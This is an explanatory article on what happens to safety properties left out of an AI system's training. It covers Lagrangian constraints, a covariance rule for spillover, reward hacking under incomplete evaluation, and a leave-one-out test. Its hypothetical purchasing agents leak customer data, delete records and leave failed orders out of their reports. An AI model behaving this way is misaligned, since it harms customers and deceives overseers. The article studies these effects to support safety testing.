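# Training a policy on only some safety properties: failures on the rest, and whether safety transfers

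## What does it mean to train a policy on only some safety properties?

A safety property is a checkable statement about how an AI system should behave, such as "never exceeds the authorised budget". Developers train a system to respect some safety properties and leave others out, because nobody thought of them or because checking them costs too much. How this training affects the omitted properties is an empirical question. A system that learns not to overspend may also become more careful with customer records, treat them as before, or begin to mishandle them because that has become the easiest way to finish the job. The question arises for both simulated robots and chatbots, and the same mathematics describes both cases.

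### Policies, rewards and constraints

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions or answers. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, a large function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in a situation, such as a camera image or a question, and outputs probabilities for what to do next. A reward is a number that scores what the system did. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. For example, a chatbot begins as a network that can only continue text from the internet, and fine-tuning turns it into one that answers questions.

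A designer could try to express safety through the reward alone, but it is often easier to state the goal and the limits separately. The standard way to do so is the constrained Markov decision process, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, brought to neural-network policies for simulated robots. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its possible states, the available actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and the reward for each step. The constrained version adds a set of cost functions, each with a limit. Write R(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average, Cᵢ(π) for the total of cost number i that it runs up on average, and dᵢ for the limit on that cost. The problem is then:

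maximise R(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i = 1, …, m

Each line Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ is a constraint, which expresses a safety property as a limit on an expected cost. (In long tasks, Achiam and most others discount later costs, giving them less weight.) If the cost is 1 for an attempt that breaks the property and 0 otherwise, Cᵢ(π) is the violation rate, and a limit of 0.05 allows violations in 5% of attempts.

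Because expected cost is an average, a limit on it leaves room for dangerous behaviour in states that the policy seldom visits, as Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*. A driving policy could meet its collision limit over a year of ordinary traffic and still get one unusual junction wrong every time.

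### Penalties and slack

Most algorithms do not handle the constraints directly. They fold them into the reward as penalties:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − Σᵢ λᵢ (Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0

The number λᵢ is the penalty weight, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier. It sets how much reward a violation costs. Training changes the policy so as to raise L, and in parallel a second rule adjusts each weight:

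λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η (Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ))

where η is a small step size. The weight climbs while the policy is over the limit, falls while it is under, and never drops below zero.

Automatic adjustment is useful because a good weight is hard to guess. Achiam and colleagues rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a safe zone narrower than that circle. When the penalty's weight was fixed at 1, the robot pursued reward and accumulated enormous penalties, and when it was fixed at 5, the robot kept penalties low but never learned to earn any reward.

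A constraint has slack when the policy stays below the limit with room to spare. At the best solution π*, and provided that the penalty form and the original problem have the same optimal value, every constraint satisfies

λᵢ (Cᵢ(π*) − dᵢ) = 0

so either the cost sits exactly at its limit or the weight is zero. The name for this condition is complementary slackness. In *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer describe the weight of a slack constraint as "switched off": the constraint exerts no force on the solution. A toy problem in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this concrete. The smallest value of x² with x at least 1 is at x = 1, and the matching weight is 2. Loosen the constraint to "x at least −1" and the answer moves to x = 0, which satisfies the constraint easily, and the weight falls to 0. Nothing in the solution would change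 if someone deleted the constraint altogether.

In *Safety as a Budget*, for example, Han (2026) fine-tuned a small vision-language model, which answers questions about images and text, under two limits: at most 10% harmful assistance and at most 10% refusals of harmless requests. A second model scored the answers to estimate both rates. After Han corrected these estimates, the weight on refusals ended at 0.00, with a measured refusal rate of 4.0%, while the weight on harm settled near 1.9. (The basic reward still favoured answering harmless requests, so the zero weight removed only the extra push from the limit.) Without the correction, the scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, and the weight on refusals climbed to between 1.5 and 3.0, although the policy refused only about 2% of harmless requests. Whether a limit is slack therefore depends on the rate measured during training,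 which may differ a good deal from the true rate.

A safety property that nobody wrote down has no term in L. While a constraint is slack, it has no effect on training either. But if the policy drifts and the constrained cost passes its limit, the constraint's weight rises again and pushes the policy back, whereas L has no weight that could do this for the missing property.

### The trained and the untrained set

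A safety property is trained if violations of it affected the training signal. Untrained properties had no part in that signal, and evaluators measure them only after training, if at all. A property can be untrained even when the developer has written a rule for it. For example, if the detector for deleted files never fires during training, a rule against deleting files doesn't change the policy.

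In practice, training always leaves out some safety properties, partly because nobody can list every harm in advance. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every such disruption. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the rest.

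Developers may also know and care about a safety property but rarely or never train on it, because it is hard to measure. For example, Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside a stray phone. The reliable check is to ask people whether they have lost anything, but the robot's owners cannot do that after every item during training.

Training can fail to prevent rare violations because they may never occur during training. Suppose a policy breaks some property once in 100,000 attempts and training consists of 10,000 attempts. There is about a 10% chance that training includes even one violation. If it includes none, the penalty for violations has no effect, however large it is. A harm that rare may still occur daily in a system with many users.

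### Three outcomes

Training on one set of properties can do three things to a property outside it. Transfer is a fall in the untrained property's violation rate that the training caused. Compensatory failure is a rise that the training caused. The remaining possibility is no change. All three definitions are causal, so each needs a comparison with a matched control, a model that receives the same amount of data and computation but not the safety signal under study. If vⱼ stands for the violation rate of untrained property j, the quantity of interest is

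Δⱼ = vⱼ(safety-trained policy) − vⱼ(matched control)

which is negative for transfer, positive for compensatory failure and close to zero for no change.

In a hypothetical example, a language model works as a purchasing agent that orders office supplies. Its developers penalise only overspending, and then measure four properties.

| Violation | Matched control | Safety-trained policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
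| Exceeds the authorised budget (trained) | 30% | 3% | Training worked |
| Sends customer data to a supplier (untrained) | 40% | 22% | Transfer |
| Deletes records without permission (untrained) | 60% | 60% | No change |
| Leaves failed orders out of its report (untrained) | 8% | 15% | Compensatory failure |

The 60% figure for deleted records is by far the worst, but it is not a compensatory failure. The control deletes records just as often, so the agent was already unsafe in this respect and the penalty on overspending made no difference. That penalty did produce almost half of the 15% figure for incomplete reports. The deletions are the greater concern when deciding whether to release the agent, but the incomplete reports show the effect of the safety training.

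Comparing the agent before and after training would not isolate the safety penalty's effect either. Suppose the model deleted records in 45% of attempts before this training, and the rate then rose by 15 points both in the agent trained with the penalty and in the control. Learning to place orders caused the rise, but the before-and-after comparison would make the penalty look responsible.

### Three neighbouring problems

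A trained property can fail on new tasks, as when the purchasing agent keeps to its budget for stationery but overspends when it books travel. Amodei and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, distributional shift, and give the example of a robot whose cleaning strategies suit an office but are dangerous on a factory floor. Han measured a case in which safety did carry over to unfamiliar inputs. HADES is a collection of harmful requests hidden in specially optimised images, and Han did not use it for training or for calibrating the scorer. The model with the two limits gave harmful help on 12.8% of these requests, against 28.9% for a model trained with the standard algorithm without limits. Because harmful assistance was a trained property, this result is not evidence that safety transfers to untrained ones.

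A loss of capability can look like safety transfer, because a policy that does very little breaks very few rules. Achiam's robot with the penalty weight of 5 is an example. Similarly, a purchasing agent that stopped placing orders would improve on every row of the table above. Violation rates therefore mean little without a measure of whether the system still does its job. Han tested the vision-language model on 300 general questions from the MMBench benchmark and found no change in its score. Han also counted refusals of harmless requests separately.

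An attacker searches for inputs on which a property fails, so a property may hold in nearly all ordinary use and still fail under attack, whether or not the model was trained on it. Training against attacks does not by itself add to the properties being trained. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a chatbot to avoid 14 listed categories of harm. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model and added successful kinds of attack to the training prompts. This exposed the model to a wider range of inputs, but the safety labels still referred to the same 14 categories.

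### How the scheme applies to language models

For a language model, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the answer, and the policy is the model itself. The usual way to supply a reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example answers. They then collect people's choices between answers to the same prompt and train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards answers with high scores. Lambert stresses that the score is at best a proxy for what people want. Other kinds of preference training skip the reward model and learn from the choices directly.

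Safety properties enter this process in several forms, few of which look like a constraint with a limit. Refusal data pairs harmful requests with refusals for the model to imitate, and the mixture of examples takes the place of d and λ. In preference data, people or another model mark the safer of two answers as the better one. Han observes that developers of such datasets for vision-language models fix the safety target when they gather the data. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a judge model uses to score each answer, so a criterion such as "reveals private information", with a negative weight, acts as a penalty with a fixed λ.

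Dai and colleagues' method follows the mathematics most closely. Their annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a reward model and a cost model on these judgements, then alternated between updating the chatbot and updating the penalty weight. Over three rounds, the share of answers that human reviewers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The test prompts included a set written for the same 14 categories, so this result mainly measures safety on the properties used in training. The method also combines all 14 categories into one cost, so the average cost can stay under its limit while the cost in one category exceeds it.

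Later variants loosen some of these restrictions. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) mentions versions with several costs or with constraints on particular categories of unsafe content. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one that replaces the limit on the average cost with a high-confidence guarantee. This stronger guarantee still doesn't cover harms that the cost leaves out.

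How clearly we can separate trained from untrained properties depends on the form of the data. A rubric or a list of harm categories specifies the properties it covers, but an annotator who prefers one answer may be reacting to its tone, a factual slip or a privacy problem, and the reward model can learn any of these. When Dai and colleagues asked for one overall preference, annotators agreed with each other 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. So calling a property untrained after ordinary preference training is partly a guess about what the annotators noticed.

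Which properties count as untrained also depends on the stage of training under study. A property left out of a language model's latest stage may have been the main target of an earlier one. Its violation rate may then start low, so transfer can lower the rate only a little, while the rate could still rise a lot.

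## Why can meeting some constraints make a policy worse on others?

A penalty lowers the reward for one way of doing a task, so the policy learns whichever other way has the highest reward. If that alternative violates a safety property the policy wasn't trained on, the safety training has replaced one violation with another.

Suppose the purchasing agent has three ways to fill an urgent order. It can pay for express freight and exceed its budget (route A), give a supplier the customer list in return for a discount (route B), or keep to the budget, keep the list private and deliver late (route C). The budget is the only constraint it was trained to meet.

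| Route | Reward | Violation | Net reward, penalty λ on overspending only | Net reward, penalty λ on both violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Exceeds the budget | 10 − λ | 10 − λ |
| B | 9 | Leaks customer data | 9 | 9 − λ |
| C | 6 | None | 6 | 6 |

Without a penalty, the agent takes route A, where it overspends on every attempt but never leaks. Any penalty above 1 on overspending alone makes route A worth less than 9, so the agent switches to route B, where it never overspends but leaks on every attempt. A heavier penalty doesn't help, because route B is still worth 9 and route C only 6.

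An equal penalty on both violations lowers the scores of routes A and B by the same amount. Route A therefore stays one point ahead of route B, and route C scores highest only when the penalty exceeds 4. A penalty of 2 would end overspending if it applied to overspending alone, but if it applies to both violations, route A still scores highest.

A limit on overspending has the same effect as the penalty. If the limit allows overspending in 5% of attempts, the best policy takes route A in 5% of attempts and route B in the other 95%. The automatic adjustment described earlier would settle at a weight of exactly 1, where the two routes are worth the same.

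The outcome depends on which route earns the second-highest reward. If route C earned 9.5, the same penalty would lead the agent to route C, which is safe, and leaks would stay at zero. If route A also leaked data and route C came second, the penalty would end the leaks too, so safety would transfer. Nobody could tell from the agent's record before training which route was second-best, because the agent always took route A.

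### The covariance rule

Language models choose at random among many possible answers, and developers usually limit how far training can move them. They do this by charging the policy for departing from a starting policy π₀. The charge is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' probabilities differ. A small β allows large departures. Let r(y) be the reward for answer y to one fixed prompt, and let c₁(y) be 1 if the answer breaks the trained property and 0 otherwise. The training problem is then:

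maximise E[r(y) − λ c₁(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Its exact solution is

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) exp((r(y) − λ c₁(y)) / β) / Z_λ

where Z_λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its net reward. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* uses this form for a single safety cost, and Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, prove it for any number of constraints.

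The formula gives the effect of the penalty on an untrained property. Let c₂(y) be 1 if the answer breaks the untrained property, and let w(y) stand for π₀(y) exp((r(y) − λ c₁(y)) / β). The violation rate of the untrained property is

E[c₂] = Σ c₂(y) w(y) / Σ w(y)

A small increase in λ changes each w(y) at the rate −c₁(y) w(y) / β. Differentiating the fraction then gives

dE[c₂]/dλ = −(E[c₁c₂] − E[c₁] E[c₂]) / β = −Cov(c₁, c₂) / β

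For violations that either happen or don't, the covariance is the share of answers with both violations, minus the share expected if the two were unrelated. If the violations tend to occur in the same answers, the covariance is positive and a penalty on one reduces the other. If they tend to occur in different answers, the covariance is negative and a penalty on one increases the other. Huang and colleagues derive the same quantity for many constraints, as the matrix of second derivatives of the function they minimise to find the penalty weights. They use this matrix to show that good weights are easy to compute. Each off-diagonal entry also gives the effect of one constraint's weight on another property.

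The table applies the rule, with β = 1, to two hypothetical purchasing agents. Their behaviour at λ = 0 is the matched control, and the λ = 1 columns show the effect of penalising overspending. Figures are rounded.

| Behaviour | Violations mostly separate, λ = 0 | λ = 1 | Violations mostly together, λ = 0 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overspends only | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Leaks data only | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
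| Does both | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Does neither | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| **All overspending** | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| **All leaks** | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Each λ = 1 column is calculated by multiplying the probability of each overspending behaviour by e⁻¹, about 0.37, and rescaling so that the column adds up to 1. When the violations mostly occur separately, the covariance is 0.10 − 0.50 × 0.30 = −0.05, and leaks rise from 30% to about 35%. When they mostly occur together, the covariance is 0.25 − 0.15 = +0.10, and leaks fall to about 21%.

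Both agents start with the same violation rates, 50% for overspending and 30% for leaks, and the penalty cuts overspending equally in both. A developer who measured each property separately could not tell which agent would leak more after training, because that depends on how often the two violations occur together.

The penalty makes attempts that keep to the budget more common, without changing how often leaks occur among them or among overspending attempts. For the agent with mostly separate violations, leaks occur in 20% of overspending attempts and 40% of the others, so the overall leak rate rises towards 40% as the penalty grows. For the agent with mostly joint violations, leaks occur in 50% of overspending attempts and 10% of the others, so the overall rate falls towards 10%.

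This also limits how much the untrained property can worsen. If the control breaks the trained property at rate p₁ and the untrained one at rate p₂, a penalty on the trained property can raise the untrained rate to at most p₂ / (1 − p₁). If the control overspends in 5% of attempts, leaks can rise by at most about a twentieth of their original rate, but if it overspends in 95%, they can rise up to twentyfold. Large compensatory failures are therefore possible only if the policy relied heavily on the penalised behaviour.

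The three-route agent is such a policy. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities for the three routes and trains with β = 1. At λ = 0 it takes route A in 72% of attempts, route B in 27% and route C in 1%. At λ = 4 it takes route B in 91% of attempts and the other routes in about 4.5% each. Route C now scores as well as route A, but the agent still rarely takes it because route B scores three points higher than both.

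### Evidence for the rule, and its limits

The derivative describes a small change in the penalty, but an exact result also exists for large changes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They prove that the change in any behaviour between a base policy and the trained one equals its covariance with the exponential of the reward, divided by the normalising constant. If the control serves as the base policy and a yes-or-no penalty as the (negative) reward, their theorem gives

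Δ₂ = −Cov₀(c₁, c₂) × (1 − e^(−λ/β)) / (1 − p₁ (1 − e^(−λ/β)))

where Cov₀ is the covariance under the control. For the agent with mostly separate violations, this is 0.05 × 0.632 / 0.684, or about 0.046, which matches the rise in the table.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether such a calculation predicts the direction of change. For each question with a mistaken user, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of questions. They then had a model produce several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, which supports the prediction. However, selecting among finished answers doesn't change the model's parameters,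 so the experiment does not show how well the calculation predicts the effects of training.

The rule describes a single prompt. With many prompts, the correct quantity is the average of the covariances within each prompt, as Huang and colleagues' formula shows. A covariance computed from pooled records can have the wrong sign. Suppose half of the agent's requests are routine, and it commits neither violation on them. On the other half, which are urgent, it only overspends in 30% of attempts, only leaks in 30%, does both in 30% and does neither in 10%. Among urgent requests, the covariance is 0.30 − 0.36 = −0.06, and a penalty of 1 on overspending raises leaks from 60% to 66%, or from 30% to 33% across all requests. The pooled records misleadingly suggest that safety would transfer, because each violation has a rate of 30% and both occur together in 15% of attempts, above the 9% expected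 if they were unrelated. The violations appear together in these records because both occur only on urgent requests, and the penalty doesn't change how many requests are urgent.

The covariance must also be computed from the policy's own answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies corrections that remove one known bias from a reward model, such as a preference for long answers. It constructs four situations that have the same reward, correction and results on a fixed test set, and differ only in the starting policy. After training, one policy improves without picking up a new bias, one improves but picks up a different bias, one picks up a different bias without improving, and one gets worse without picking up any. No score computed on that test set could distinguish these outcomes. The paper also reports a case of substitution in practice, where a penalty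 on length made a language model's answers shorter but more overconfident.

Another assumption is that training reaches the exact optimum, but real training stops earlier and learns only from the answers the policy produces. If the policy never tries route B during training, it gets no reward for switching to it when overspending is penalised, however high that reward would be. With graded costs or rewards, stronger training can also reverse the direction in which a behaviour changes. Shapira and colleagues show that a few rare answers with very high rewards can outweigh the average under strong optimisation, so a behaviour that first declines may later increase.

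The derivation also lets the probabilities for each prompt change independently. In a neural network, the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt, so training on one prompt can change behaviour on another.

Asymmetric spillover is one sign that this matters. Because Cov(c₁, c₂) equals Cov(c₂, c₁), the rule implies that a small penalty on overspending affects leaks exactly as much as an equal penalty on leaks affects overspending. But *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that spillover between trained traits is often asymmetric. For example, fine-tuning a model to be spiteful changed its reasoning style far more than fine-tuning its reasoning style changed how spiteful it was.

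That result alone does not refute the rule, because the rule is symmetric only for small changes. For the agent with mostly separate violations, a very large penalty on overspending raises leaks from 30% to 40%, while a very large penalty on leaks raises overspending from 50% to 57%. The traits also have no natural common unit. But the same paper finds strong links between seemingly unrelated traits, and the rule takes such links as inputs without explaining them.

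### When every property competes for the same resource

The covariance rule takes as given how often violations occur together. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) offers a theory of why improving one thing can make another worse. It models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot that maximises a proxy based on only some of them. The person's total utility in state s, U(s), increases with every attribute. The proxy increases with every attribute it includes and ignores the rest. Each attribute has a lower bound.

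A state of the world is possible only if F(s) ≤ 0, where F increases strictly with every attribute. One can think of F as the resources a state requires minus the resources available. Reducing any attribute therefore frees resources for the others.

They prove (Theorem 1) that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its lower bound there. If one were still above its bound, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not be final.

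Theorem 2 concerns the person's total utility. It requires that, for every level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under this condition, any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, however low u is, provided that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Without the condition, at least one incomplete proxy does not force utility down in this way.

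The paper illustrates the model with a system that recommends online content. The four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Total utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts at (5, 5, 5, 5), which gives the highest possible total utility, 20. If the designers tell the system to maximise the sum of revenue and engagement quality, it ends at about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). That sum rises from 10 to 14.1, but total utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

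Optimising an incomplete objective can help at first. Suppose a system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where utility is 16, and shifts resources evenly towards the first two attributes. Utility rises to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), then falls to 14.1 by the end. The final loss is limited because the attributes can't fall below zero. The unlimited losses in Theorem 2 require attributes that can become extremely bad.

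These results depend on the assumption that all attributes compete for a single resource. Even slight competition is enough, because the robot keeps trading one attribute for another until no trade improves its objective. Some safety properties do compete in this way. For example, if an agent has a limited number of steps, checking a supplier's credentials leaves fewer steps for finding a low price. But leaving the customer list out of an email uses no resources, and leaking it wouldn't free any up. The trade in the proof of Theorem 1 is then unavailable, so optimisation gives the agent no reason to lower privacy.

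Other violations take extra resources. Breaking into a supplier's computer takes more steps than sending a normal order, so pressure to save steps would discourage it. Safety properties can also support each other. Reading an order carefully helps an agent both stay within budget and notice personal data, so training on one of these properties may improve the other. The model gives no reason to expect compensatory failure when safety properties don't compete.

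Theorem 1 also follows one fixed objective as optimisation continues, whereas safety training changes the objective, a difference that Lamparth and colleagues point out. The theorem therefore doesn't compare a safety-trained policy with its control. In the content example, suppose the control maximises revenue and engagement quality, and the designers add diversity to the objective. The system now ends at about (5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0), and total utility rises from 14.1 to 17.3. Well-being is zero with or without the addition, so it counts as unchanged. The model explains why an untrained property can end up in a terrible state. The added training can make it worse only if the property is still above its minimum in the control, for example because optimisation stopped early or because a KL penalty kept the control close to the starting policy.

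Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose preventing the losses by keeping attributes the objective omits at their current levels, having people update the objective regularly, or doing both.

Later theory also limits how much one can conclude from an incomplete objective alone. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any error in an objective, however small, allows some proxy that leads to catastrophe. But the proxy in the proof is artificial, and the paper notes that not all proxies are catastrophic. It predicts, but does not prove, that the most natural ones will do well when the permitted error is small.

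In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study fixed objectives that score outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and catastrophe comes from an agent that is very good at finding high-scoring outcomes. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount then avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Similarly, in the three-route example, an agent that could not work out that a supplier would trade a discount for customer data would respond to the penalty by taking route C.

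### Rewarding only the work that can be measured

Economists studied the same problem in employment contracts. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask how to pay a worker who has several duties when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills the tests measure and less on developing curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

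Let t₁ be a teacher's effort on basic skills and t₂ the effort on higher-order thinking, which the school cannot measure. V(t₁, t₂) is the private cost of these efforts to the teacher. The teacher may enjoy some teaching without extra pay, so unpaid effort can be above zero. If the school pays an amount α for each unit of t₁, the teacher chooses efforts that satisfy

V₁ = α and V₂ = 0

where V₁ and V₂ are the costs of slightly more effort on each task. The second equation must still hold after the school raises α, which means that

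change in t₂ = −(V₁₂ / V₂₂) × change in t₁

V₂₂ is positive because each additional hour on a task is harder than the last. Whether t₂ rises or falls therefore depends on V₁₂, which measures whether work on basic skills makes work on higher-order thinking harder or easier. If both compete for the same hours, V₁₂ is positive and t₂ falls. If preparing a lesson well helps with both, V₁₂ is negative and t₂ rises. This is the economic counterpart of the covariance rule, since the same reward can raise or lower t₂ depending on how the two tasks interact.

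Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should reward a measured task less when it competes with an unmeasured one, and more when the two support each other. Sometimes the employer should not reward the measured task at all. In one of their models, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, a fixed fee is better than any bonus for punctuality. This result assumes that the contractor will willingly do some work for a fixed fee and has no preference about how to divide it between the two tasks. The comparable case in machine learning is a starting policy that already behaves well, where training on a narrow reward could displace the good behavior.

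Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this economic model to AI systems. They begin with four axioms:

- The quality of the work has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited budget of effort.

A fifth axiom, used only for agents with tools, is that the number of quality dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools.

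In their model, effort eᵢ on dimension i produces quality g(eᵢ), with diminishing returns. The designer gives that dimension a true importance wᵢ. The evaluation gives each measured dimension a reward weight rᵢ. An "alignment gap" between 0 and 1, written γ here, represents how strongly the evaluation drives the agent, as opposed to the designer's real aims. The agent divides its effort as if the importance of each dimension were

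γ rᵢ + (1 − γ) wᵢ if the evaluation measures it, and (1 − γ) wᵢ if it does not

Dividing this by wᵢ gives the distortion index Dᵢ. For unmeasured dimensions the index is always 1 − γ, the lowest value in the system.

Proposition 1 states that an unmeasured dimension never receives more effort than it would under the ideal allocation, and that total quality is below the ideal. The proof uses a lemma that when the weights change, the dimension whose weight shrinks most relative to the others cannot gain effort. The lemma holds because if that dimension did gain effort, every other dimension would have to gain too, and the total would exceed the budget.

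However, the proposition does not follow from the four axioms alone. Suppose the evaluation gives a single score equal to the designer's true total. The axioms hold, because one score is fewer than the number of dimensions, but an agent that maximises that score behaves ideally. The result also requires that some dimensions do not affect the reward at all. Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score makes the problem worse because it compresses so much information. But in their own model the distortion depends on the weight each dimension has in the reward, and one overall score can give weight to all of them.

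The proposition also compares the trained agent with the ideal rather than with the agent before training. It can therefore hold even when training improves an unmeasured dimension, for example by raising the agent's effort on it from a tenth of the ideal to a seventh.

A numerical example tests the distortion index. It has three dimensions of equal importance, w = (1, 1, 1), with quality equal to the square root of effort, a budget of 3 and an alignment gap of 0.5. The evaluation measures the first two dimensions, with reward weights of 1.2 and 3. Because quality is the square root of effort, the agent divides effort in proportion to the squares of its effective weights.

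| Dimension | Reward weight | Distortion index | Ideal effort | Actual effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, measured | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 2, measured | 3 | 2.0 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 3, unmeasured | none | 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 |

According to Corollary 1(b) of the paper, a measured dimension with an index above 1 receives more than the ideal effort. Dimension 1 is a counterexample, because its index is 1.1 but it receives a third less than the ideal. Whether a dimension receives more than the ideal depends on how its index compares with the others. In this example, it needs an index above about 1.35, because dimension 2 takes so much of the budget.

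The matching claim about indices below 1 is also false. If the reward weights were 0.5 and 0.9, dimension 2 would have an index of 0.95 but receive 1.58, well above the ideal. The index ranks dimensions correctly when they have equal importance and the same returns to effort, but it does not identify which of them get too much.

With the same numbers, an agent without a reward for dimension 2 would put about 2.12 units of effort into dimension 1 and 0.44 into each of the others. Adding that reward reduces effort on the unmeasured dimension from 0.44 to 0.14, which is compensatory failure measured against the agent without the reward. Effort on dimension 1 also drops, from 2.12 to 0.66, although its own reward has not changed. Both declines happen because all three dimensions share one budget, an assumption that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results also depend on.

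Wang and Huang acknowledge that effort on a measured dimension may also improve an unmeasured one. They argue that this reduces the shortfall from the ideal but doesn't eliminate it. This side benefit could still be large enough to leave the unmeasured dimension better than in the control.

### Does the problem grow with the number of tools?

Wang and Huang argue that when an agent uses tools, such as a web browser, a database or an email account, each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools give at least 5,050. If developers evaluate five dimensions per tool, they cover 50 of the 55 dimensions with 10 tools, but only 500 of the 5,050 with 100. In Proposition 2, they state that if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the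 share of dimensions evaluated approaches zero as tools are added.

That part follows from the axioms. The proposition then concludes that distortion also keeps growing, and the paper describes the severity of reward hacking as increasing "without bound". The proof cites Proposition 1 to support the claim that distortion rises as coverage falls, but Proposition 1 shows only that some distortion exists.

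In the model itself, distortion can shrink as coverage falls. Keep the square-root returns, equal importance and alignment gap of 0.5, and let the evaluation measure two dimensions with a reward weight of 3 each. Then increase the total number of dimensions:

| Number of dimensions | Share measured | Effort on each unmeasured dimension, relative to the ideal | Total quality, relative to the ideal |
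|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 9% | 90% |
| 10 | 20% | 25% | 80% |
| 100 | 2% | 77% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 97% | 99% |

As the number of unmeasured dimensions grows, total quality falls at first and then recovers. The agent puts too much effort into the two measured dimensions, but their share of the budget shrinks as more unmeasured dimensions are added. The agent undervalues all the unmeasured dimensions equally, so it divides the remaining effort among them correctly. The same happens whenever coverage approaches zero, if the dimensions remain equally important and the reward weights stay fixed.

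This example doesn't show that agents become safer with more tools. A few of the unmeasured dimensions might matter far more than the rest, and each new tool may open another route like B in the three-route example. Whether unmeasured quality declines as tools are added is therefore an open question. The paper reports no experiment on it, but Wang and Huang propose giving the same base model tool sets of different sizes and measuring its quality on dimensions the evaluation leaves out.

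## How can safety on untrained properties be tested?

Researchers can run a version of Wang and Huang's proposed experiment on safety properties. They train the policy on all but one property, then measure the one they withheld.

### Leaving one property out

Suppose the developers of the purchasing agent have written ten safety properties and want to know what happens to customer data when nobody trains on it. The test has five steps:

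1. List the properties, and write a check for each one that gives a yes-or-no verdict on a single attempt.
2. Hold out "never sends customer data to a supplier" by switching off every penalty, label and rubric criterion that refers to it.
3. Remove training examples that would teach the held-out property anyway.
4. Train one model on the other nine properties, and a matched control without any of the nine safety signals.
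5. Give the starting model, the control and the safety-trained model the same test tasks, and count how often each one sends out customer data.

Step 3, overlap filtering, matters because one example often involves several properties. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied whether different kinds of harm depend on the same parameters in a language model. When they used malware prompts to find the parameters and privacy prompts to test them, they first excluded requests for malware that steals personal data. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) filtered their training categories for the same reason.

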